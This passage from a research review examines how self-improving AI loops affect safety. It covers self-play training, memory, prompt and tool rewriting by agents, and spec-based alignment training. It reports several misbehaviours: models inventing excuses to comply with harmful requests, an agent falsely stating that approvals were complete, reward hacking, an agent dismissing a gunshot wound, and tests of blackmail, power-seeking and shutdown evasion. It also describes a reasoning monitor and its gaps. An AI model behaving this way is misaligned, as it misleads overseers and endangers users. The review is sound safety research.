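- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

A correct solution earns 1, while wrong answers and formatting errors incur penalties. The model also earns a reward for setting a useful problem:

setter's reward = 1 − solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails

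This formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver ever manages, although Zhao and colleagues say that moderately difficult tasks get the most. A task solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one solved four times gets 0.5. Rewarding harder tasks more keeps the training near the limit of the model's ability.

The loop began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder's average score on programming tests from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average on mathematics tests, which were not part of the training, rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Larger models gained more. Training the model to set better problems contributed only a little. The general Qwen2.5 7B model's overall average rose from 39.8% to 46.8% with that training and to 45.4% without it.

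The system rejects programs that import packages capable of damaging the computer. Nothing in the rewards concerns how the model should treat people.

Zhao and colleagues did notice some worrying text. A version based on Llama 3.1 8B wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment", reported several such passages and concluded that the method still needs human oversight.

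This is weak evidence about the effect of the loop. The paper doesn't count such passages or compare them with what Llama wrote before training. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so it neither favoured nor discouraged the remark.

### Models that argue themselves into complying

Even without self-play, training a model to reason can make it much more likely to help with harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer and had been trained on harmless material such as mathematics and code. On 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before this training and 60% to 95% of the time after it.

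In roughly 20% to 60% of these cases, the model made up an excuse that the user hadn't given. It might assume that someone asking how to commit a crime was a security professional testing defences, or that the question was hypothetical. The s1.1 models did this after training on only 1,000 reasoning examples, in which Yong and Bach found none of the common excuses.

The models could still recognise harm. When asked directly, they classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model had also noted in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. Guo and colleagues found much the same after ordinary fine-tuning.

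Yong and Bach propose that reasoning training makes the model more compliant in general, and that the excuses it writes then make the request seem less harmful. To test this, they looked for patterns in the internal activity of s1.1-7B that tracked compliance and perceived harmfulness. When the model wrote an excuse, they regenerated that sentence until it contained none, leaving the earlier text unchanged.

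| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Artificially strengthening the pattern for perceived harmfulness after an excuse also made the model refuse more often. This is good evidence that excuses have an effect, at least in the one model examined closely. But many harmful answers followed reasoning with no excuse, so the general rise in compliance probably matters more.

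The researchers' remedy supports this interpretation. When they added 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 training examples, the new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse, but the model was less compliant overall and refused anyway.

Most of these models did not train themselves. The s1.1 models, for instance, learned by copying other models' reasoning. But UniReason and Nvidia's Nemotron, which Yong and Bach describe as trained only by reinforcement learning, also became much more compliant. Copying may therefore not be the whole cause of this change, though Yong and Bach's description might cover only the last stage of the two models' training.

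### Lower safety scores after self-play

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of Absolute Zero. It compares four of the released models, each with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. The first three columns show how often a judge considered the model's responses to harmful requests safe. The last shows how often the model refused requests for malicious software.

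| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Refusals on RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

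Every score fell. Some of the drops would be weak evidence on their own, such as the 4.5 points on HarmBench, which amount to 18 of 400 requests. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 prompts, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain drops of 6 to 9 points.

Greater skill may account for part of the decline. HarmBench's judge does not count vague or very short answers as harmful, and for coding requests it checks for actual code. A failed attempt to help therefore counts as safe, so a model's safety score can fall as it becomes more competent, even if it is no more willing to help. The HEx-PHI score also depends on skill, because Shao and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it received the worst of five grades, meaning that it fully carried out the request.

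Counting refusals of malicious coding requests avoids this problem, because a model that writes useless code has still not refused. The smaller Coder model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one. These prompts resemble the training tasks more closely than ordinary conversation does, and every task in Absolute Zero rewards an attempt at an answer. The training may have taught the models to try to solve any coding request.

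To see when the decline happened, Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards throughout. This doesn't establish that self-play causes the decline, since a long run on human-written tasks might produce the same result.

Safety also declined in two models trained as agents. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored lower on a safety test for agents after AgentGen trained it to plan, using tasks and environments generated by a language model. SEAgent operates a computer, and a second model gives it harder tasks as it improves. After training, its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

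Completing an unsafe task also takes skill, so a better agent would score worse on that measure even with the same intentions. But according to GPT-4o, which judged its behaviour separately, SEAgent also intended to carry out unsafe tasks more often. In one example, the original agent refused to insert a horrific image into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, while the trained agent started editing. The results varied by category. Unsafe behaviour rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in tasks involving "I am not a robot" checks. However, the 140 tasks were spread over ten categories, so each category contained few tasks.

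Shao and colleagues also tried a short round of safety training after self-play. It raised the HarmBench score of the Qwen2.5 7B model from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering most of the loss.

### Evidence that safety survives

Cho and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion from experiments that accompanied their theorems. They compared eight trained models, each with the model it had started from. Six had been trained with verifiable rewards and two by supervised fine-tuning. The tests contained 1,418 harmful or sensitive prompts in five sets. One judge rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and another decided whether it was harmful.

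| Training | Change in harmfulness score (95% interval) | Change in share of harmful answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards | −0.019 (−0.040 to 0.006) | −3.2 points (−4.1 to −2.3) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) | +24.8 points (22.7 to 26.7) |

On average, verifiable rewards left the models as safe as before or slightly safer, while supervised fine-tuning made them much less safe. But the results varied widely. The figures below combine the five sets for each model, weighting each set by its number of prompts.

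| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 26.0% → 28.6% | 64.6% → 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% → 51.0% | 63.6% → 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% → 39.4% | 63.6% → 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Verifiable rewards, code | 14.5% → 15.2% | Not reported |
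| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 14.5% → 16.9% | 77.2% → 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 9.8% → 13.8% | 81.6% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% → 25.0% | 81.6% → 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8% → 44.1% | 81.6% → 91.6% |

The whole improvement comes from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5 Math, a specialised model that gave harmful answers to most of the prompts. In the other four runs, the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 2.4 points. The 4-point rise for the 32-billion-parameter model is too large to plausibly be sampling error.

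Even the improvement in Qwen2.5 Math is doubtful, because the other judge's rating barely changed on the largest set of prompts, from 2.90 to 2.86 in one run and to 2.76 in the other. The models may have become less specific in their harmful answers without becoming more cautious.

The same 32-billion-parameter model still lost much less safety when trained with verifiable rewards (4 points) than with supervised fine-tuning (15 or 34 points). But the fine-tuned models also learned far more. Of 30 difficult competition problems, they solved 14 and 12 more than before, while the model trained with verifiable rewards solved one more. The experiment doesn't show how much each method would reduce safety for the same gain in skill.

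### Explaining the conflict

Much of the disagreement between Shao and colleagues and Cho and colleagues disappears when one compares runs that started from the same model. Both studies include Qwen2.5 7B, and both found that it gave more unsafe responses after training. The share of unsafe responses rose by 2.7 to 6.2 percentage points after Absolute Zero, depending on the test, and by 2.6 points after training on human-written mathematics problems. These figures are only roughly comparable because the prompts and judges differ.

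Qwen2.5 7B and the other starting models for Absolute Zero are base models, without the full post-training of an assistant. They gave unsafe responses to about a third of HarmBench requests before self-play, so these runs are weak evidence of how well carefully trained refusals would survive it. The instruction-tuned models in Cho and colleagues' experiments are better evidence, and they lost between 0.6 and 4 points.

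The KL penalty is a less convincing explanation for the small losses, because it was too weak to have held the model close to its starting point. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 for the larger model and 0.0001 for the smaller ones. By their formula, with β at 0.001, a path that succeeds one percentage point more often than another gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times its weight. If training had reached the optimum the theory describes, almost all the weight would have gone to the most successful paths.

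The change was probably limited because training stopped long before the optimum. Cho and colleagues used early stopping, and their larger model's mathematics scores barely changed. The gradual decline that Shao and colleagues saw over 200 steps suggests that longer training would have reduced safety further. Nemotron also fits this pattern, since its developers prolonged its reinforcement learning. But nobody has varied the length of training and the strength of the penalty separately while testing safety.

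The choice of test prompts also matters. None of Cho and colleagues' five sets focuses on malicious code, where Absolute Zero did the most damage. Their model trained on programming seemed almost unchanged, but it might have stopped refusing malicious coding requests without the tests detecting it. They also found that the wording around each prompt affected how harmful the answers were. Yong and Bach counted even answers with a low grade on a five-point harm scale as harmful, and this stricter standard helps explain their much higher figures.

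None of these studies isolates the effect of self-play. That would require training copies of one model for the same number of steps on coding tasks from three sources:

- tasks that the model keeps inventing as it improves
- a fixed set of tasks that the original model invented
- a fixed set of tasks that people wrote

The rewards and safety tests would have to be the same for all three. If safety fell equally in each, the cause would be reinforcement learning on code, not self-play. Zhao and colleagues came close to this experiment when they compared training both roles with training only the solver, but they measured only skill. The results so far for Qwen2.5 7B are compatible with self-play adding nothing to the loss of safety or doubling it.

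### When cheating passes the check

In the experiments described so far, the check worked as intended, even if it covered too little. A model can also learn to earn a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Software tests are vulnerable to this because a program can pass by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

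Absolute Zero has some protection against this. In induction tasks, the model sees half of the examples, and its program must also work on the other half, so memorising the visible ones is not enough. Other checks are looser. For example, the system runs each new program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, since a program with random results has no fixed answer. A program that gives a different output one time in ten would still pass 82% of the time.

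Cheating has more influence on training when problems are hard, because it makes up a larger share of the rewarded attempts. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 2% of its attempts and the cheat always works. Cheats make up 6% of the rewarded attempts if honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, but 67% if honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time. A training loop that keeps selecting problems at the edge of a model's ability therefore gives any working cheat a strong advantage. Absolute Zero's reward rules partly limit this, because the model gets no reward for setting a problem that it can always solve by cheating.

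A learned cheat could also affect behaviour outside the task. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code led to misaligned behaviour in other areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Shao and colleagues distinguish this from their own results because people chose the insecure examples in advance. A loop with a faulty check could generate bad examples without anyone choosing them and reward the model for producing more. This is a reason to expect wider harm from reward hacking, though Betley's experiment did not involve a loop.

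One possible remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as passing the tests by any means, and remove it afterwards. They hope the model will learn to cheat when told to, and so learn less of a general tendency to cheat. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes work by other groups in which the method prevented emergent misalignment and, when used during reinforcement learning, reduced reward hacking.

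The post also lists weaknesses that matter for repeated training. In some cases, more passes through the training data reduced the benefit, so protection that holds for one round might fade over ten. A good instruction is also hard to choose in advance, because how strongly it brings out the behaviour only roughly predicts how well it protects. And the faulty check remains in place, so developers would still need separate tests, kept out of the training loop, to tell whether a higher pass rate meant better programming.

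## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own memory, prompts and tools

An agent can also get better at its work while its weights stay fixed. After a task, it writes a note about what worked. Before a later task, a program finds the relevant notes and adds them to the prompt. The model itself is unchanged but receives a different input:

answer = model(standing instructions + retrieved notes + new task)

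An agent that rewrites its own memory creates a loop because it reads its old notes when it writes new ones. Rewriting memory, prompts and tools doesn't require access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can build such an agent.

An agent that follows a note it saved in one setting can breach a norm in another, even if the note was useful at first. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script to check the health of a software service and saves a note about the procedure. When the user asks it to run the check in a later session, the agent follows the note and exposes login credentials, although nobody asked for them and no attacker was involved.

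### Stored strategies and lost refusals

Shao and colleagues, who also tested models that had trained their own weights, ran a similar experiment with a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder 480B. The agent worked on 50 real software problems for three rounds and summarised strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the final strategies in its prompt. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests that led to a successful attack, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Meanwhile, the agent's success rate on 50 software problems rose from 46% to 60%.

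Capability rose and alignment fell, but the cause is less clear. The prompt with the strategies was longer and included an instruction to use past experience to help complete the current task. Either difference could make the agent less likely to refuse. Shao and colleagues tested only the final set of strategies, so we can't tell whether three rounds reduced alignment more than one. The agent solved seven more problems than before, but some of that gain could come from remembering particular solutions if the practice problems overlapped with the test problems.

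Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ruled out prompt length as the explanation for the rise in harmful behavior in their own experiments. (This is a different team from the one that built Absolute Zero.) Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks and retrieved three stored items at each step. With GPT-4o as the model, experience raised the share of harmful web-browsing tasks the agent carried out from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the stored items with padding of the same length in the standing instructions, the share was 38%. Across the five models in this comparison, experience raised the rate by 5 to 16 percentage points, while padding raised it by at most 3.

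The stored items described how to get things done and gave no examples of declining. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these items push the agent towards acting. However, some of the added harm arose because the agent had become more competent. In the household tests, the researchers attributed 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses, depending on the model, mainly to stored items that corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent could then complete tasks that formatting errors had previously blocked.

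The padding test also does not show whether it matters who wrote the experience. A manual written by people, with the same kind of worked examples, might weaken refusals just as much. Storing the agent's refusals alongside its successes reduced the harm, but the agent also refused more harmless requests.

### When past success is a bad guide

An agent can also learn from its notes to pursue the wrong goal. Shao and colleagues built 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case's prompt contained records of past actions and their ratings, and typically defined success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100.

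In one customer-service case, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy only 2%. When a user asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the user's latest order without answering. In a medical case, reassurance had a 99% success rate and sending people to an emergency room had a 1% success rate, because past patients had resented false alarms. When a user reported a gunshot wound to the chest, Gemini advised rest and deep breathing and cited the ratings as its reason. Claude Sonnet 4, given a similar question and record, told the user to call emergency services.

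On average, the seven models gave inappropriate responses in 71.8% of cases. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. No model responded inappropriately without the records, even though the prompts still defined success by satisfaction. The combination of a narrow goal and a skewed record therefore caused the failures. But the researchers wrote the records by hand, so the cases show how models respond to a misleading memory but not how often they would create one.

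In one simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memory while handling 100 requests. Its safety stayed stable until about the 60th request. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to favour refunds. This is limited evidence, because the simulation covered a single scenario with ten test questions at each check. The published scoring instructions for the simulated customer come from a sales scenario and give high marks only to a seller who lies, so it is hard to tell how ordinary customers would have rated the agent.

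### Tools and workflows

A stored tool can cause mistakes when an agent reuses it for a new task. In one case from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a program that makes two folders identical. It later reused the program to update a single settings file on a live system, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder.

The researchers also gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and encouraged the agent to create a tool, and the second was similar but raised a security risk. The agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of these cases the stored tool was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The researchers didn't compare these agents with ones that wrote fresh code each time, so the experiment doesn't show that reusing tools makes agents less secure.

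The workflow experiment did compare results before and after optimisation. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for better ways to organise calls to Qwen2.5 72B on coding problems. The best arrangement asked the model for three separate solutions and had it choose one. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while the refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

This could happen even if the model had not become more willing to help. If the model refused independently on each of three attempts 36.3% of the time, and the final step always chose code over a refusal, only 0.363³, or 4.8%, of requests would end in a refusal, which is close to the measured rate. The calculation is rough because attempts by the same model are not independent. But in an example from Shao and colleagues, the final step did choose the most complete malicious program over two that only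 pretended to contact the attacker's server.

They then tried to repair both systems by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and told the workflow's final step to avoid unsafe solutions.

| What changed | Success on coding tasks | Refusals of malicious requests | Refusals after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies, Qwen3-Coder 480B | 46% → 60% | 99.4% → 54.4% | 66.9% |
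| Workflow, Qwen2.5 72B | 81.6% → 93.3% | 36.3% → 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory repair recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals, and the agent still solved 60% of the software problems. In the cases with misleading records, the repair reduced inappropriate responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. A prompt helped more when agents had to inspect outside software. When told to assess safety first, Qwen3 235B declined to package 69% of projects containing hidden malicious code, up from 7%. Shao and colleagues recommend automatic security scans for tools that agents write themselves, but did not test the scans.

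### Agents compared with a twin that cannot change

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each self-changing agent with a twin that can't rewrite anything. The agents act as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The benchmark has 48 sequences, each with five tasks the agent can learn from, followed by five safety tests. Depending on the sequence, the self-changing agent may rewrite its instruction files, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills, but it can't make further changes during the safety tests.

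One agent, built on Kimi K2.5, wrote itself a rule to assume standard delegation thresholds whenever a task needed approval. When the user later asked it to tell a vendor coordinator that a record was still pending, the agent drafted a long packet in which it stated that internal approvals were complete and that finance and legal had cleared the matter.

Das and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna with each of the three kinds of rewriting. The self-changing agents completed 47.2% of the 720 safety-test tasks, while their twins completed 35.7%. The self-changing agents did better in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was Kimi with tools and skills, whose changes made its tools less useful for other tasks. But the self-changing agents had 316 safety failures that a judge model traced to something they had stored, and the twins had none.

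The twin had zero failures because of how the researchers chose the tests. An automated search started with 12 candidate safety tests per sequence and kept five that the twin completed safely. It then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the self-changing agent failed and the twin passed. The rate of 316 in 720 therefore shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

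A fairer comparison includes every version the search tried. The self-changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and their twins failed 833 of the same number (24%). This comparison is still biased, because the search was looking for failures by the self-changing agents. Only the self-changing agent failed in 514 cases, and only the twin failed in 242. Those 242 cases, 7% of the total, roughly indicate how often the two agents differ by chance. At that rate, a search through five versions of a test would find at least one apparent success about 30% of the time, even if no harmful lesson was involved. The count of 316 therefore depends heavily on the judge that traced each failure to a stored change.

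Das and colleagues also counted some disclosures as privacy failures when the user had asked for them. In one case, an agent built on Grok 4.3 had made a permanent rule to include full insurance identifiers in paperwork. In the test, the user wanted to warn a friend about being late for dinner and explicitly asked the agent to include member numbers and banking details, which it did. The twin disclosed less, but it arguably failed to follow a clear instruction.

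As a safeguard, they built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before the agent acts. With Kimi, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by instructions or memory but only 55% of those caused by tools, because a flaw inside a program may not appear in the agent's reasoning.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of an agent's memory after increasing amounts of ordinary work. They then gave the same requests to the agent with each copy and to an agent without memory. Violations caused by memory became more common as the memory grew. The main test set contained only requests that at least one system had already failed, but a random sample showed the same trend at lower rates. Changing the order of the earlier work made little difference, so the memory's contents mattered more than their order. The study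 is better evidence of a general trend than SEABench, but it covers only safety, and most of the office assistants stored past correspondence rather than lessons for improving their work.

### Prompts that models write for themselves

A developer might try to spot such changes by reading what an agent writes about its values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted one and tried it in test conversations. It then adopted the draft, rejected it or declared itself finished. Stroganov ran each model three times with a request to become better, three times with a request to become happier and three times with no set goal, for 54 runs in total.

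Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, usually within a few versions. GPT-4o did so in only one of nine runs. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and the model still had not stopped.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as stated values in most of each model's runs, starting with the first version. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. The wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later version dropped all the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier version had used.

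Stroganov also checked whether the new prompts were better. For a sample of changes from the runs where the model was asked for improvements, he generated answers to the same question under the old and new prompts. The model that had written the prompts then chose between the answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers.

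| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The new prompt won only 18 of the 76 comparisons. Most of the Claude models' wins came from comparing their first prompt with an empty one. Because each model judged its own answers, an outside test might have found differences that the models missed. Still, there is little sign that capability rose, so these runs can't show whether alignment keeps pace with capability.

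For a related reason, the stated values are weak evidence of conduct. The same model wrote every version, and the five models that Stroganov could still test stated similar values when simply asked, so the values may persist only because a model keeps describing itself in the same way. The text of a prompt is also a poor guide to behaviour, since GPT-4o kept replacing much of its prompt with no detectable change in its answers. Text about one subject can also change behaviour in another, as when strategies for fixing software nearly halved a coding agent's refusals. A direct test, which Stroganov leaves for future work, would give the model harmful requests under its first and last prompts.

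### Whether deleting a lesson restores the old behaviour

The weights never changed in these experiments, so damage from fine-tuning cannot explain the results. The coding agent that complied with many malicious requests used the same model that refused almost all of them when it ran without the stored strategies. The cause must be the notes, instructions, tools or workflow around the model, or chance variation between runs. But this doesn't show that self-improvement caused the results, because memories written by researchers also misled the models.

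Erasing everything the agent has stored should therefore restore its earlier behaviour, provided the company supplying the model has not changed the model in the meantime. The agent would also lose what it has learned. The coding agent would go from solving 60% of the software problems back to solving 46%.

Deleting only the harmful lesson is harder because agents write new notes from old ones. In a test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system produced 967 notes from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting an original message leaves its content in any notes derived from it. One version of mem0, a memory system for agents, also copied the text of deleted memories into a history table. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes tracing and withdrawing everything derived from a deleted item, then repairing what can be kept.

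Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that deleting a memory record did not reduce how much of the information the agent leaked. Telling the agent to forget the information also failed when the researchers probed for it. They succeeded by returning the agent to the point just before the information arrived and replaying the later work without it. The resulting agent was indistinguishable from one that had been fully reset, and the process needed up to nine times less recomputation than a full reset.

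Yao and colleagues tested whether agents could forget information and preferences, but not whether forgetting restores refusals the agents had lost. To test whether removing one lesson restores safe behaviour, researchers would need to compare the agent with a copy that lacks only that lesson. Das and colleagues described this comparison but did not run it.

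## Experiments that aim the loop at the norms themselves

The training loops described so far rewarded mathematics, code, agreement or general helpfulness, so any change in conduct was a side effect. Developers can also train conduct directly. Conduct can rarely be checked mechanically, so these loops need some other standard, and most use a written document.

The approach began with Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using written principles and revises it. It then trains on the revised answers. People still write the principles, but they no longer have to mark every answer.

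### SIGMA: dilemmas that differ in one fact

Zhang and colleagues, at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, had the model write the training tasks and the marking schemes as well. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B a Model Spec adapted from Claude's constitution, with chapters on safety, ethics and helpfulness. The method, SIGMA, works as follows:

1. Invent situations. The researchers supplied twelve fields, such as medicine and games, and three sources of trouble: a malicious user, a malicious instruction in outside material, and bad motives in the model itself. Qwen turned these into 935 short scenarios.
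2. Write dilemmas in pairs. The two versions differ in one fact that changes what the model should do. Each comes with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet.
3. Check each pair. Qwen confirms that a sample good answer passes the rubric, that sample bad answers fail it, and that nothing in the rubric contradicts the Spec. It also tries both dilemmas without seeing the Spec, and has to fail at least one criterion. Otherwise the pair is too easy. Qwen revises rejected pairs and resubmits them.
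4. Answer the dilemmas, grade the answers and train on the result.

In one pair of dilemmas, an AI system manages the records of an ecology project and runs faster when it keeps old data. The project's leader approves an analysis that needs some of that data. In the first version, the leader also allows the system to keep the data afterwards. In the second, the approval covers only that analysis. The system should do the analysis in both versions but keep the data afterwards only in the first. A model can't pass both by always being cautious or by always taking what it can get.

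Qwen produced 7,137 accepted pairs, which the researchers used in two separate ways. For supervised fine-tuning, Qwen answered each dilemma 16 times with the Spec in its prompt. The program kept the answer that met the most criteria among those that fully followed the Spec. Qwen then learned to produce the same reasoning and answer without the Spec. This is a filtered form of self-distillation, with a Model Spec in place of a cue such as "I like Owls".

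For reinforcement learning, the reward was

reward = share of rubric criteria met × share of relevant Spec sections followed

An answer that meets five of six criteria and follows three of four relevant sections earns 5/6 × 3/4, or 0.625. Qwen scores both parts from the final answer alone, so training does not directly reward or penalize the written reasoning.

### What SIGMA changed

The researchers tested conduct in settings that look quite unlike the training dilemmas. AgentHarm gives a model tools and 176 harmful tasks, along with 176 harmless tasks that need the same tools. Agentic Misalignment makes the model an email agent at a fictional company. The agent learns that it is about to be replaced, and it has a chance to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die. InstrumentalEval tests for power-seeking, such as evading shutdown, and SycophancyEval tests whether the model ends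 on the right answer after a user challenges it.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Power-seeking (lower is better) | 56.6% | 19.7% | 28.9% |
| Correct after a user's challenge | 84.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
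| Refusals of harmless requests | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Following exact instructions | 91.5% | 92.1% | 88.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 85.2% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86.8% | 84.7% | 87.0% |

Conduct improved while capability stayed roughly level. The fine-tuned model lost two to three points on both knowledge tests, and the other model lost three points on following instructions. Each drop is small enough that chance might explain it, but neither model showed a general gain in capability. SIGMA is therefore evidence that a model can improve its own conduct with little loss of capability, but not that the two improve together.

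The results for conduct vary in strength. The 95% intervals before and after fine-tuning overlap for AgentHarm (22.6 ± 5.0 and 14.8 ± 4.2) and for sycophancy. The fall in Agentic Misalignment is far too large to be chance, but that test has only three scenarios, each run 300 times. The narrow interval shows that the model now behaves well in those three scenarios, but it is little guide to how the model would behave in others.

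The power-seeking score is also hard to interpret because a model can lower it substantially just by refusing to take part in the test. When the researchers switched off the original model's reasoning, its score fell from 56.6% to 17.1%, lower than either SIGMA model scored with reasoning on. They attribute the drop to more refusals.

### Which parts of the method matter

SIGMA's elaborate dilemmas account for less of the improvement than readers might infer from the headline figures. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on simpler prompts that it had written without the Spec or rubrics. One comparison used the critique-and-revision method from Constitutional AI. Another used Deliberative Alignment, in which the model reasons about the Spec while answering and then learns to reason the same way without seeing the Spec.

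| Training | AgentHarm, harmful | AgentHarm, harmless | Agentic Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 76.6 | 79.1% |
| Fine-tuning: Constitutional AI, simple prompts | 26.0 | 78.3 | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuning: Deliberative Alignment, simple prompts | 15.5 | 71.8 | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuning: SIGMA | 14.8 | 76.7 | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement: Spec reward only, simple prompts | 16.4 | 74.8 | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement: Spec reward only, SIGMA's dilemmas | 26.7 | 78.1 | 16.0% |
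| Reinforcement: both rewards, SIGMA's dilemmas | 14.9 | 76.9 | 9.0% |

Deliberative Alignment on simple prompts produced about 90% of the reduction in Agentic Misalignment. The dilemmas seem to help the model distinguish misconduct from harmless work, since SIGMA's model still completed as many harmless tasks as before, while completion fell by nearly five points with Deliberative Alignment. That fits the design of the pairs, which penalise needless caution as well as misconduct.

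The most puzzling result is that rewarding only adherence to the Spec on SIGMA's dilemmas raised the AgentHarm score from 22.6 to 26.7. The intervals overlap, so the increase may not be real. If it is, a plausible reason is that the Spec reward is too coarse. It averages over the relevant sections, so an answer that breaks one of six still earns 0.83, and some sections reward helpfulness. A rubric instead specifies the decisive act, such as keeping data without permission. The model also completed slightly more of the harmless tasks (78.1 against 76.6), as one would expect if it had become more willing to carry out any task.

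However, the same reward on the simpler prompts lowered the harmful score to 16.4. Rewarding adherence to a Spec therefore doesn't raise harm in general, and the cause must involve the dilemmas or chance differences between training runs. Zhang and colleagues did not test any explanation. They found that the rubric reward alone lowered the AgentHarm score to 16.1 but did not help on Agentic Misalignment, so each reward improved behavior that the other did not.

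The contents of the Spec mattered too. With only the safety principles, the model misbehaved least, but its score on harmless tasks fell to 66.8. With only the helpfulness principles, harmful tool use did not decrease. Cutting the Spec down to its headings weakened the effect, so the explanations under them also contributed.

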